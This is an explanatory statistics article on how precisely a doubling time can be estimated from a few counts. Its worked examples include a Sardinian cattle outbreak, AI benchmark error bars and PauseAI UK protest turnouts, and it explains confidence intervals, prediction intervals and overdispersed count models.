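# Inferring exponential growth from a handful of counts

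## What does it mean to say that a count is growing exponentially?

A count grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. The growth can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 2 per cent a year, or fast, as in a bacterial culture that doubles every twenty minutes. Epidemiologists, economists and technology forecasters all use the term, usually together with a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. The doubling time is often estimated from very few numbers, such as the turnouts at a handful of protests, a research field's headcount in five successive years, or the scores of a dozen AI models. How much such a short series can establish depends on how the numbers were produced and what someone wants to conclude from them.

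In symbols, exponential growth is

y(t) = y₀ · e^(rt)

where y₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start, e is the constant 2.718... and r is the growth rate. To find the doubling time, set y(t) equal to 2y₀ and take natural logarithms of both sides. That leaves rt = ln 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r, and it is the same wherever on the curve one starts. The rate r runs a little below the familiar percentage. Growth of 50 per cent a year means r = ln 1.5 = 0.405, and a doubling time of 1.71 years. At low rates the two nearly agree, which is why 70 divided by the percentage gives a good rough doubling time (35 years for the savings account).

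Two hypothetical newsletters each have 100 subscribers in their first year. One grows by half every year, while the other gains 50 subscribers every year.

| Year | Grows by half | Its logarithm (base 10) | Gains 50 | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 150 | 2.18 | 150 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 225 | 2.35 | 200 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 338 | 2.53 | 250 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 506 | 2.70 | 300 | 2.48 |

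On an ordinary graph, the first newsletter's curve bends upward. Its base-10 logarithms rise by 0.176 every year, because multiplying a number by 1.5 adds log 1.5 to its logarithm, so they form a straight line when plotted against time. The second newsletter forms a straight line on the ordinary graph and a flattening curve in logarithms. A logarithmic scale builds the conversion into the axis by giving equal ratios equal distances, so 100 to 200 takes up as much room as 200 to 400. In natural logarithms, the line for exponential growth is ln y(t) = ln y₀ + rt, and its slope, r, is the growth rate. The standard way to estimate r, called a log-linear fit, is therefore to take logarithms of the values, fit a straight line against time, and read off the slope.

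### Four things that people call counts

Real points never sit exactly on the line, and how far they stray depends on what somebody counted.

**Events in a period.** *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic* (Loi, Muroni and colleagues, 2026) counted the Sardinian farms on which a cattle virus broke out each week. The weekly number rose from 4 to 14 over the first four weeks. If events happen independently, a count that averages N typically differs from its average by about √N, so chance alone typically changes a count of 4 by about half and a count of 100 by about a tenth. Incomplete detection is another source of error. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, an early analysis of the Wuhan outbreak, estimated that the authorities were identifying only 5 per cent of infections there in the first three weeks of January 2020. A constant 5 per cent would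 not affect the growth rate, since multiplying every count by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. But if detection had risen from 5 to 10 per cent while the number of infections stayed the same, reported cases would have doubled.

**The size of one event.** For a protest of 10,000 people, the √N rule gives an error of 100 people, or 1 per cent, which is far too small. People do not decide independently whether to march. They come in groups, and rain or a news story can change the plans of thousands at once. Somebody also has to estimate the size of the crowd. Errors here tend to be large and proportional to the size of the event.

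A headcount of researchers on a given date is a stock, and it has little random scatter if the list is complete. Its errors are mostly about who belongs on the list, and they persist because most of the people on it this year were on it last year. A running total is the extreme case, a stock that nobody ever leaves. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted the same model to the new cases per week and to the running totals. Both fits were about right on average. But the running totals were much smoother, because each one contains all the earlier ones and their errors, and this made the fits to them look more precise than they were. Their 99 per cent ranges contained the true transmission figure only about 25 per cent of the time.

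A benchmark score for an AI model is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of the resulting chance error, is then √(s(1−s)/n) for a score s on n questions. A model that passes 84 per cent of a 164-question programming test has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. The standard error can be larger when questions come in related groups. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised it from 0.44 to 1.34 points. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. By the formula, two models scoring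 near 75 per cent on separate sets of 2,500 questions must differ by about 2.4 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Scores also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a score of 60 per cent cannot double. Estimating a doubling time for AI ability therefore requires converting scores into a measure with no upper limit, such as a time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time.

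### The slope and the next value

Loi and colleagues estimated the growth rate of the Sardinian outbreak at 0.366 a week, which means 44 per cent more outbreaks each week. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.053 to 0.684, or from 5 to 98 per cent a week. For the doubling time, they simulated 5,000 epidemics from their fitted model and estimated it in each. Their estimate was 1.9 weeks, with an interval from 0.9 to 9.2 weeks.

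Suppose the same epidemic could happen many times, with chance varying the counts, and someone computed a 95 per cent confidence interval for the growth rate each time. If the model's assumptions hold, 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true rate. The percentage describes how often the method succeeds, and any single interval either contains the true rate or does not, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They include among the assumptions that nobody chose the analysis based on its results. More loosely, the interval can safely be read as the range of growth rates that fit the data reasonably well, provided the model is right.

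Training does not seem to stop people from misreading confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and about 2 per cent recognised all six as false. A common error is to treat the interval as a forecast of later results. Even when a second study is exactly like the first and every assumption holds, its estimate falls inside the first study's 95 per cent interval only about 83 per cent of the time, because the second estimate has its own error.

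The gap is wider when forecasting a single new value than when forecasting another estimate. Penn State's course example *SLR Estimation & Prediction* uses a straight line fitted to skin-cancer deaths and latitude in 49 American states. At 40 degrees north, the interval for the average death rate runs from 144.6 to 155.6 per 10 million people. The interval for a single place at that latitude runs from 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide, because it includes the scatter of individual places around the line as well as the uncertainty in the line itself.

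For a growing count, time takes the place of latitude. If σ is the typical scatter of the points around the line, the variance of the error in predicting a new value at time x is

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where n is the number of points, xᵢ are their dates and x̄ is the average date. The 1 is the new value's own scatter. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. Five yearly counts make a telling case. For year six, the three terms are 1, 0.2 and 0.9, so doubt about the slope already matters almost as much as the scatter. For year ten they are 1, 0.2 and 4.9, and the slope dominates.

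More data shrink the last two terms towards zero but do not reduce the first, because, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) puts it, "there is always some noise around the regression line". The same lecture notes cover converting results from logarithms back to ordinary numbers. For a prediction interval, an analyst can simply convert the two ends. A margin of plus or minus 0.3 in natural logarithms means multiplying or dividing by 1.35, so the interval around a forecast of 500 runs from 370 to 675. This doesn't work for an interval around the average, because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers is not the logarithm of the numbers' average.

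In three randomised experiments, described in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that even people who work with statistics for a living confused the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. Someone who reads a narrow interval for a growth rate as a narrow forecast for next year's count makes the same mistake.

### Three claims of rising strength

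"It is doubling every two weeks" can mean that the quantity has risen, that it has risen by the same proportion in each period, or that it will keep rising that way. People move from one claim to the next without noticing, though each needs more evidence than the one before.

Two values obtained in the same way are enough to show that a quantity has risen, provided they differ by more than their errors. The Sardinian counts of 4 and 14 roughly meet this standard. If both weeks had had the same underlying rate, chance would have produced a split at least that lopsided about 3 per cent of the time. But that figure assumes that someone picked the two weeks in advance. To avoid an arbitrary choice, Loi and colleagues had a program select the growth phase as the run of weeks in which counts rose, up to the peak. This makes the choice repeatable, but it also guarantees that the selected counts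 rise. The evidence for a rise is therefore somewhat weaker than the 3 per cent figure suggests, and the confidence interval also somewhat overstates the evidence because it takes the window as given.

A steady proportion is harder to establish. Two values always yield a doubling time: divide ln 2 by the natural logarithm of their ratio and multiply by the time between them. The two newsletters have identical counts in the first two years, so this calculation gives both a doubling time of 1.71 years, even though only one has a constant doubling time. Their counts first differ in the third year, at 225 and 200, and the errors in most real counts would hide a gap of that size. Establishing exponential growth requires enough points to show that the steps on a logarithmic scale are equal, and some check that a different curve would fit worse. The method of counting must also stay the same. *Doubling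 Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*, for example, treats a longer doubling time as a sign of slower transmission only if the reporting rate has not changed.

In Sardinia the four points lay close to the fitted curve. But the curve has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate, so four points are a weak test of whether the growth was exponential. Waiting for more data does not always help. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, notes that an epidemic's growth rate falls over time, and that a fast epidemic yields few data points before this happens. A longer window therefore provides more points, but the growth rate is less constant over it.

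Claiming that growth will continue requires evidence from outside the series, namely a mechanism that keeps producing the growth, room for it to continue, and perhaps a record of similar trends that lasted. *Five different sources of error* (2016), a statistician's blog post about forecasting, distinguishes between uncertainty about a model's estimated parameters, uncertainty about whether the model was right for the past, and uncertainty about whether it will stay right. A confidence interval covers only the first, and is calculated on the assumption that the model was right and will stay right.

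Extrapolation also magnifies any error in the growth rate. The first estimates for Wuhan put the doubling time of infections at 6 to 7 days. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, later used travel data and case reports from across China to put it at 2.3 to 3.3 days. Over thirty days of unchecked growth, the early figures imply a 20- to 32-fold increase, and the later ones a 550- to 8,400-fold increase.

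If outbreaks in Sardinia had kept growing at a rate of 0.366 a week, the weekly count would have risen from 14 to about 260 in eight more weeks. Instead it fluctuated and fell, and there were 68 locally transmitted outbreaks in the whole season, from June to October. The growth phase ended on 11 July. The authorities had by then restricted animal movements and begun culling, but the vaccination campaign did not start until twelve days later.

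## How well can four or five counts fix a doubling time?

PauseAI UK is the British branch of a campaign to stop developing the most advanced AI systems until someone knows how to build them safely. Its director, Joseph Miller (not the Miller of *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), wrote in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that its protests had grown roughly exponentially, with attendance doubling about every 7 months. He hedged the claim with "(very) roughly", but the trend mattered to the group's plans. In one of its two scenarios for success, protests keep doubling every 7 months until an AI catastrophe short of extinction brings a million people to Westminster.

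Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker whose documentary PauseAI UK had screened in Parliament, calculated that the trend alone would increase the number of marchers from 300 in February 2026 to about 10,000 in early 2029. It would reach a million at the end of 2032.

Trazzi also doubted the trend itself. Trazzi read the post's chart as showing the same turnout in November 2023 and May 2024, a surprisingly low turnout in February 2025, about 75 people in June 2025 and about 300 in February 2026. But PauseAI organised the February 2026 march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already does. According to the post, the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so about 150 people were marching for a pause. Trazzi put the turnout of pause supporters at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, and did not see a clear 7-month doubling in those figures. The 40 is presumably for June 2025, although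 Trazzi had just put that turnout at about 75.

Miller accepted most of this. He replied that he had not meant the 7-month figure to be taken as precise, and that the chart's main point was that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. He called February 2025 an anomaly because he had been busy and had put far less work into organising that protest, and he said attendance always depends on that work. He agreed that 300 might overstate the trend because the march was a joint one, but said PauseAI's own sign-ups showed a similar trend. He thought 150 was a bit too low, since PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both. He also stressed that all the numbers were rough. They record the most people present at any one time, and the February 2026 crowd was too large to see all at once. Pull the Plug had estimated it at 500.

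The two agreed on a good deal, but they left open how much we can learn about a doubling time from four such numbers, which can be calculated.

### Fitting the line

The dates matter as well as the counts. PauseAI's list of past protests puts the one at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the date *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) had announced. PauseAI (2025) dates the protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters to 30 June 2025. The joint march was on 28 February 2026, and PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 in a press release that day. For May 2024, the middle of the month is close enough. Here are the larger set of counts and the straight line that best fits their logarithms, leaving out February 2025 for now.

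| Months since 1 Nov 2023 (t) | Count (y) | ln y | t minus average t | Count on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.00 | −13.55 | 14 |
| 6.4 | 20 | 3.00 | −7.15 | 27 |
| 19.9 | 75 | 4.32 | 6.35 | 102 |
| 27.9 | 300 | 5.70 | 14.35 | 224 |

The formula for the slope of a log-linear fit is

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) ln yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date, here 13.55 months. The top of the fraction comes to 47.25 and the bottom to 481. The slope is therefore 0.098 a month, which means growth of about 10 per cent a month and a doubling time of 7.1 months. Miller's figure is a fair description of these four counts.

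Its precision follows from the same formula. The slope is a weighted sum of the logarithms, in which each point has the weight (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². Suppose that each logarithm equals its true value on the line plus an independent error of typical size σ. When independent errors are added up, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The variance of the slope is then

σ² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² / [Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]² = σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

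and its square root is the standard error of the slope, σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². There are only two ways to make it smaller: less scatter around the line, or dates spread further from their average.

Since σ is unknown, we estimate it from the misses in the table. In logarithms they are 0.32, −0.30, −0.31 and 0.29, and their squares add up to 0.378. We fitted both the line's height and its slope to the four points, which leaves n − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom, so we divide by 2 instead of 4. Taking the square root gives σ = 0.435, meaning that a typical protest was larger or smaller than the trend by a factor of about 1.5. The standard error is 0.435 / √481, or 0.0198.

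With plenty of data, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Using that multiplier here would put the doubling time between 5.1 and 11.7 months. But four points can lie close to a line by luck, which makes the estimate of σ too small. An estimate of 0.43 from two degrees of freedom is, on its own, compatible with a true σ anywhere from 0.23 to 2.7. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which depends on the degrees of freedom.

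| Number of points | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier for a 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.45 |
| 20 | 18 | 2.10 |

For the four protests, the margin is 4.30 × 0.0198 = 0.085, so the growth rate lies between 0.013 and 0.184 a month, and the doubling time between 3.8 and 54 months. The doubling-time interval is lopsided because a growth rate close to zero means a very long doubling time. Trazzi's extrapolation covers three years, from 300 marchers in February 2026 to early 2029. Over that period, the lowest growth rate gives about 480 marchers and the highest about 220,000.

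Trazzi's series of 20, 20, 40 and 150 has a doubling time of 10.0 months. The growth rate is 0.069 a month, plus or minus 0.088, so the interval includes zero. The counts are therefore consistent with any doubling time of 4.4 months or longer, with no growth, and with slow decline.

The February 2026 march was still clearly bigger than the protest at Bletchley Park. But if turnout at a protest is commonly half or double the trend for reasons specific to that protest, then a flat start followed by one big march is weak evidence of a steady growth rate.

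Miller's point about sign-ups suggests a middle estimate. More than 100 people signed up for the June 2025 protest and about 75 came, a turnout of three-quarters at most. Three-quarters of PauseAI's 227 sign-ups for February 2026 is 170, a little above Trazzi's 150, as Miller said it should be. The series 20, 20, 75, 170 doubles in 8.5 months, with an interval from 5.1 to 25 months. This series is probably the fairest of the three measures of how fast support for a pause was growing, though the turnout rate from one other protest is weak evidence. Both 7 and 10 months lie inside all three intervals, so the counts could not have settled the disagreement.

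### The first and last counts do most of the work

In the formula for the slope, a point's weight is proportional to its distance from the average date. The protests of November 2023 and February 2026 contribute 81 per cent of the denominator of 481. If the February 2026 count had been twice as large, the doubling time would have been 5.8 months, and if it had been half as large, 8.9 months. The same changes to the June 2025 count would have given 6.5 and 7.8 months.

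The count for the February 2026 march affects the doubling time most, and it is also the most disputed. The news site Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated 300 people at the march's peak and reported Pull the Plug's total of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Using 500 instead of 300 shortens the doubling time from 7.1 to 6.1 months. For June 2025, *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* counted about 60 people and Trazzi gave 75, while Transformer recalled a few dozen at a PauseAI protest that summer. Replacing 75 with 60 lengthens the doubling time only from 7.1 to 7.3 months.

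The choice of starting point has nearly as much influence. Miller later told a local newspaper that only he and the organiser attended the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. PauseAI lists a protest there on 19–22 May 2023, which is probably the one he meant. Adding a count of 2 on that date to the 20, 20, 75 and 300 reduces the doubling time by more than a month and a half, to 5.5 months, with an interval from 3.4 to 15 that rules out the slowest rates. The same list has four other London protests in June and July 2023, all missing from the series. Starting a series at its smallest value gives a faster estimate of growth than starting it a few months later.

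The length of a series therefore affects the precision of the slope more than the number of counts in it. With equally spaced dates, going from four counts to eight over the same period reduces the slope's standard error by about a fifth, while keeping four counts and doubling the period halves it. Halving the standard error without extending the period would take 25 counts.

Extra points also reduce the multiplier. It drops from 4.30 with four points to 2.45 with eight, and with so few data this is the larger of the two gains. But the gain depends on each new point having an independent error. Two protests a month apart share organisers, volunteers and news coverage, so something that raises the count at one tends to raise it at the other.

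### Putting February 2025 back

The low turnout of February 2025 falls near the middle of the series, about 15.5 months from the start, so it hardly affects the slope. Neither Miller nor Trazzi gave a number for it. If 10 people came, the five counts are 20, 20, 10, 75 and 300, and the estimated doubling time is 7.5 months. If 15 came, it is 7.4 months, and without the February count it is 7.1.

Including the dip as a fifth point widens the interval a great deal. A count of 10 is less than a quarter of what the line predicts for that date, and it raises σ from 0.43 to 1.04. This extra scatter widens the interval more than the smaller multiplier for five points narrows it. The interval now runs from a doubling time of 2.9 months to no growth at all, and it is almost as wide with a count of 15. Leaving the dip out therefore had little effect on Miller's 7 months, but it made the series look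 much more regular.

Whether to leave out the low count depends on what the trend is meant to describe. Miller's reason for dropping it is sensible, just as an analyst would drop a reading from a day when the instrument was known to be broken. But he also said that attendance always follows the work put into organising, and if so, the high counts need the same treatment. The June 2025 protest came at the end of a training conference for volunteers from around the world, which about 60 of them attended, according to Miller. The registration page, PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), shows 96 attending and describes the planned closing protest as "our largest protest to date". Most of the 60 to 75 people at that protest may have come from the conference. A second organisation also recruited for the February 2026 march. And Miller had begun to spend most of his time on PauseAI UK only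 about a year before he wrote the post, so the organisers' effort was rising through the second half of the series.

Dropping June 2025 as well, on the grounds that it had unusual help, leaves 20, 20 and 300. The fitted doubling time is then 6.6 months, but with three points the multiplier is 12.71, and the interval runs from 1.7 months to no growth.

The alternative is to keep every protest and accept that a busy organiser is one reason turnouts vary. This seems better for a forecast, because organisers will be busy again. It also fits the record better than Miller's statement, quoted in PauseAI's February 2026 press release, that "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last".

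### The rally of November 2026

Miller wrote in June 2026 that the next aim was a protest at least twice as large as the February march. PauseAI held a rally on 21 November, 8.7 months after that march. If attendance had doubled every 7 months from 300 at the march, it would have been about 710 on that date.

The turnout is poorly reported. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article about a different march, mentions in passing that around 1,000 people attended and that PauseAI described the rally as its largest to date. The article gives neither a source for the number nor the location. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, covers what was presumably the same event, a PauseAI march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, and describes the turnout as "yüzlerce",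 or hundreds. It uses the same word for the February march, so we can't tell from it whether the crowd had grown. If PauseAI was right that this was its largest rally, 300 to 1,000 is a reasonable range for the turnout, and a 7-month doubling would give a figure well within it.

However, hardly any turnout that London was likely to see could have contradicted the fitted trend. The line fitted to 20, 20, 75 and 300 predicts 530 people for 21 November, which is less than 710 because the February march was above the line. The 95 per cent prediction interval for a single new count runs from 30 people to about 9,500. Doubling every 10 months from 300 gives about 550 people, which differs from 710 by less than the ordinary scatter of one protest.

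Refitting the series with the new count gives a more impressive-looking result, but it does little to show which report was right, because the doubling time would have been similar either way. With 1,000 people in November, the doubling time is 6.2 months and the interval narrows to 4.4–10.5 months. The new point is far from the average date, so it nearly doubles Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², from 481 to 910, whereas February 2025 had raised it only to 484. That cuts the standard error by 27 per cent, and having a fifth point cuts the multiplier by 26 per cent.

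| Turnout on 21 November 2026 | Doubling time since February 2026 | Doubling time fitted to all five counts | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No growth | 8.0 months | 5.3 to 16 months |
| 500 | 11.9 months | 7.1 months | 5.2 to 11.7 months |
| 1,000 | 5.0 months | 6.2 months | 4.4 to 10.5 months |

In the top row the protests have not grown at all for almost nine months. Even so, the fit reports a doubling time of 8 months, and does so with more apparent precision than the four earlier counts allowed. The old points still determine most of the slope, and a longer series narrows the interval even when its newest part departs from the trend. To find out whether growth has continued, it is better to compare the new count with a forecast made beforehand than to look at the updated fit. (The table also leaves out February 2025. With the dip included, all the intervals would be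 wider.)

If the turnout really was about 1,000, PauseAI's protests did not stall after February, and the group met its aim of doubling the march. Doubling times of several years, which the first four counts allowed, become hard to believe. The objection that the count of 300 included another group's supporters is also somewhat weaker, because the former partners now marched separately. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reported that Pull the Plug's own demonstration on 5 December drew hundreds. If PauseAI drew 1,000 people without its old partner, the number of pause supporters alone had grown about sixfold since February. With 1,000 added, Trazzi's series has a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the figure Trazzi had questioned, but the interval is still 3.9 to 25 months.

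The November count does not confirm that a steady process was producing a doubling every 7 months, because the campaign had an unusual surge in September. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction had brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. Miller told Foot that the group had grown "pretty steadily" for three years along an exponential curve, and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". By Miller's account, the November crowd gathered under different conditions from the earlier ones, and without the surge it might have been smaller than 710. An observer who saw only the five counts would find 1,000 close enough to the old line that they would have no reason to suspect a break.

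Even without such shocks, the two sides would have had to wait a long time for an answer. Starting from the same 300 marchers, forecasts with doubling times of 7 and 10 months move apart by about 3 per cent a month. If later counts scattered as much as the first four, the gap between the forecasts would not reach twice the typical error of a single count until the summer of 2028.

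## How much scatter should we expect around a trend in counts?

The counts for the four London protests fell above or below the fitted line by a factor of about 1.5. The width of the confidence interval depends on that figure, which came from the same four counts as the slope. It would be better to know beforehand how much scatter to expect.

The simplest model of this scatter is the Poisson model, which describes counts of independent events. Suppose a campaign has 30,000 supporters, each of whom independently has a 1 in 100 chance of coming to a protest. The average turnout is 300. Each supporter adds 0.01 × 0.99 to the variance, for a total of 297 and a standard deviation of about 17. When the individual chances are small, as here, the variance almost equals the mean, and the Poisson model makes them exactly equal. It makes little difference if some supporters are far keener than others,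 but their decisions must be independent.

Under this model, 95 per cent of turnouts would lie between 266 and 334. Real protests are much less predictable, even to their organisers. In March 2026, those behind a Boston "No Kings" rally against Donald Trump told GBH News (2026) that 180,000 people had come, nearly double what they had expected.

Turnout varies more than the Poisson model predicts partly because people come with friends. Suppose the average turnout is μ and everyone comes in groups of g. If the groups decide independently, the number of groups follows the Poisson model with a mean of μ/g. The turnout is g times the number of groups, so its variance is g² × μ/g, or gμ. At an average turnout of 300, groups of three raise the standard deviation from 17 to 30, and groups of 50 raise it to 122.

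Other influences move everyone at once. Harvard's Ash Center, in *The Real Numbers* (2024), lists the venue's location, its capacity and the weather among the things that affect the size of political rallies, and publicity and organisers' effort belong on the list too. We can represent them by multiplying the expected turnout by a random factor, the same for everybody on the day, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1/k. For any given value of the factor, the turnout still has Poisson scatter, which contributes μ to the variance on average. The expected turnout now also varies from one protest to the next, with a variance of μ²/k. The total is

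variance = μ + μ²/k

If the factor follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative, then the turnout follows a negative binomial distribution. A smaller k means larger shocks. With k = 4, the factor has a standard deviation of 0.5 and falls between 0.27 and 2.2 about 95 per cent of the time. At a mean of 300, the variance is 300 + 90,000/4 = 22,800, so the standard deviation is 151, nearly nine times the Poisson figure. The scatter of the London protests corresponds to a k of roughly 6, so k = 4 is not an extreme case.

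| Who decides | Variance | Standard deviation at a mean of 300 | At a mean of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, independently | μ | 17 (6%) | 173 (0.6%) |
| Groups of three, independently | 3μ | 30 (10%) | 300 (1%) |
| Individuals, with a shared factor (k = 4) | μ + μ²/4 | 151 (50%) | 15,001 (50%) |

Grouping causes less scatter relative to the size of a protest as the protest grows, because the decisions of many groups average out. But a wet afternoon keeps away the same share of a large crowd as of a small one.

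Statisticians call counts overdispersed when they vary more than a Poisson model predicts. *Negative binomial regression*, a statistics tutorial, gives two reasons for overdispersion: unmeasured differences between the observations, and contagion, in which one event makes the next more likely. Protests probably have both. In *Size Matters*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2015) mentions positive feedback as a possible reason why a few protests become huge: people are more likely to join a protest as it grows.

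### From scatter to the growth rate

Suppose a campaign holds five yearly marches with expected turnouts of 100, 150, 225, 338 and 506. The growth rate is 0.405 a year and the doubling time 1.71 years. An analyst who has only the five turnouts could fit a regression for counts, which models the expected count as e^(a + rt) and finds the a and r that fit best. Unlike a log-linear fit, this works even when one of the counts is zero. The standard error of r is approximately

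1 / √Σwᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where wᵢ is the weight of each count and t̄ is the weighted average date. In a Poisson regression, each count's weight is its expected value μ. In a negative binomial regression it is μ/(1 + μ/k), which is smaller and never exceeds k. If the estimated growth rate happened to be exactly right, the 95 per cent intervals would be as follows.

| Assumed scatter | Margin on the growth rate | Interval for the doubling time |
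|---|---|---|
| Poisson | ± 0.04 | 1.5 to 1.9 years |
| Negative binomial, k = 16 | ± 0.16 | 1.2 to 2.8 years |
| Negative binomial, k = 4 | ± 0.31 | 1.0 to 7.5 years |
| The k = 4 scatter, estimated from the five counts | ± 0.51 | 0.8 years to no growth |

The first three rows treat the amount of scatter as known and use the multiplier 1.96. The last row uses 3.18, the multiplier for five counts.

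Quasi-Poisson regression, a simpler remedy, assumes that the variance is θμ, where θ is a dispersion factor estimated from the data. To estimate it, the analyst squares each miss, divides it by the expected count, adds up the results and divides the sum by n − 2. As the topmodels software documentation explains, the growth rate stays the same as in a Poisson regression. Only the standard error changes, growing by a factor of √θ. For the London protests, an ordinary Poisson regression gives an interval of 5.2 to 6.6 months for the doubling time. Quasi-Poisson regression estimates θ at 10.8 and, with the multiplier for two degrees of freedom, gives an interval of 3.1 to 47 months, much like the log-linear fit.

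The two corrections can also give different growth rates, because they weight the counts differently. In quasi-Poisson regression, the last of the five marches has about five times the weight of the first. With k = 4, the negative binomial weights for the first and last marches are 3.85 and 3.97, so the regression is almost the same as a log-linear fit, in which every count has equal weight.

The choice of variance formula made a large difference in Ver Hoef and Boveng's *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression* (2007), which analysed aerial counts of harbour seals at 423 sites in Alaska over ten days in August 1998. Seals come ashore in groups and respond together to the tide and the time of day, so their counts have some of the same problems as protest turnouts. The estimated θ was 25.9, and the estimated k was about 1.3. Other conditions being equal, the negative binomial regression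 gave an estimate of 2.45 times as many seals ashore on 18 August as on the average survey date, while the quasi-Poisson regression gave 1.17 times as many. To see which variance formula was closer, Ver Hoef and Boveng grouped the counts by expected size and averaged the squared differences between observed and expected counts in each group. The negative binomial formula fitted slightly better at small sites, and the quasi-Poisson formula fitted much better at large ones.

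Five marches are too few to make that comparison, so the choice has to come from what is known about protests. Weather and publicity tend to change turnout by a proportion, so the negative binomial formula or a log-linear fit seems the better default.

### Four counts cannot measure their own scatter

Fitting two parameters to four counts leaves two degrees of freedom. If the errors are roughly normal, the sum of the squared residuals divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 95 per cent of its values lie between 0.051 and 7.38. Dividing 2 by each of these limits gives the range of the true dispersion as a multiple of the estimate.

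| Number of counts | True dispersion, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 to 40 |
| 5 | 0.32 to 14 |
| 8 | 0.42 to 4.9 |
| 20 | 0.57 to 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 |

For the London protests, the estimate of 10.8 is compatible with a true θ anywhere from 3 to more than 400. Four counts were therefore enough to reject the Poisson model, in which θ is 1, but too few to estimate θ precisely. Even if the true θ were 10, about one four-count series in ten would by chance show less scatter than the Poisson model predicts, and an analyst might conclude that the model was adequate.

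These calculations also assume independent errors, but the errors for protests held close together are rarely independent. When one turnout above the trend tends to follow another, the fitted line can absorb part of the swing, leaving residuals that are too small. Suppose five evenly spaced counts have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors, 0.25 between errors two steps apart, and so on. The usual formula then gives a standard error about a third too small, mostly because it underestimates the scatter. Five counts are too few to estimate the correlation and correct for it.

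### Borrowing a value from other protests

An analyst can instead estimate the scatter from a larger set of data. Ten campaigns with five protests each would provide 30 degrees of freedom if each campaign were fitted with its own line. The true dispersion would then lie between 0.64 and 1.8 times the estimate, provided the campaigns had similar scatter. For the five marches, a reliable outside estimate of k = 4 would let the analyst use the second-to-last row of the earlier table instead of the last, and the interval would no longer include zero growth.

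The outside data have to describe scatter around a trend, which most published figures do not. Biggs analysed a dataset, compiled by other researchers, of 7,878 American demonstrations that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1995. The median size was 201 people, the mean 2,824 and the standard deviation 19,061. Putting the mean and standard deviation into the negative binomial formula gives a k of about 0.02. But the dataset covers everything from small vigils to the largest marches on Washington, and one group's successive protests vary far less. Biggs's figures for strikes show how much the choice of comparison matters. The standard deviation was 27 times the mean for strikes across the United Kingdom, 2.8 times for Illinois outside Chicago, and 1.5 times for the city of Peoria, Illinois.

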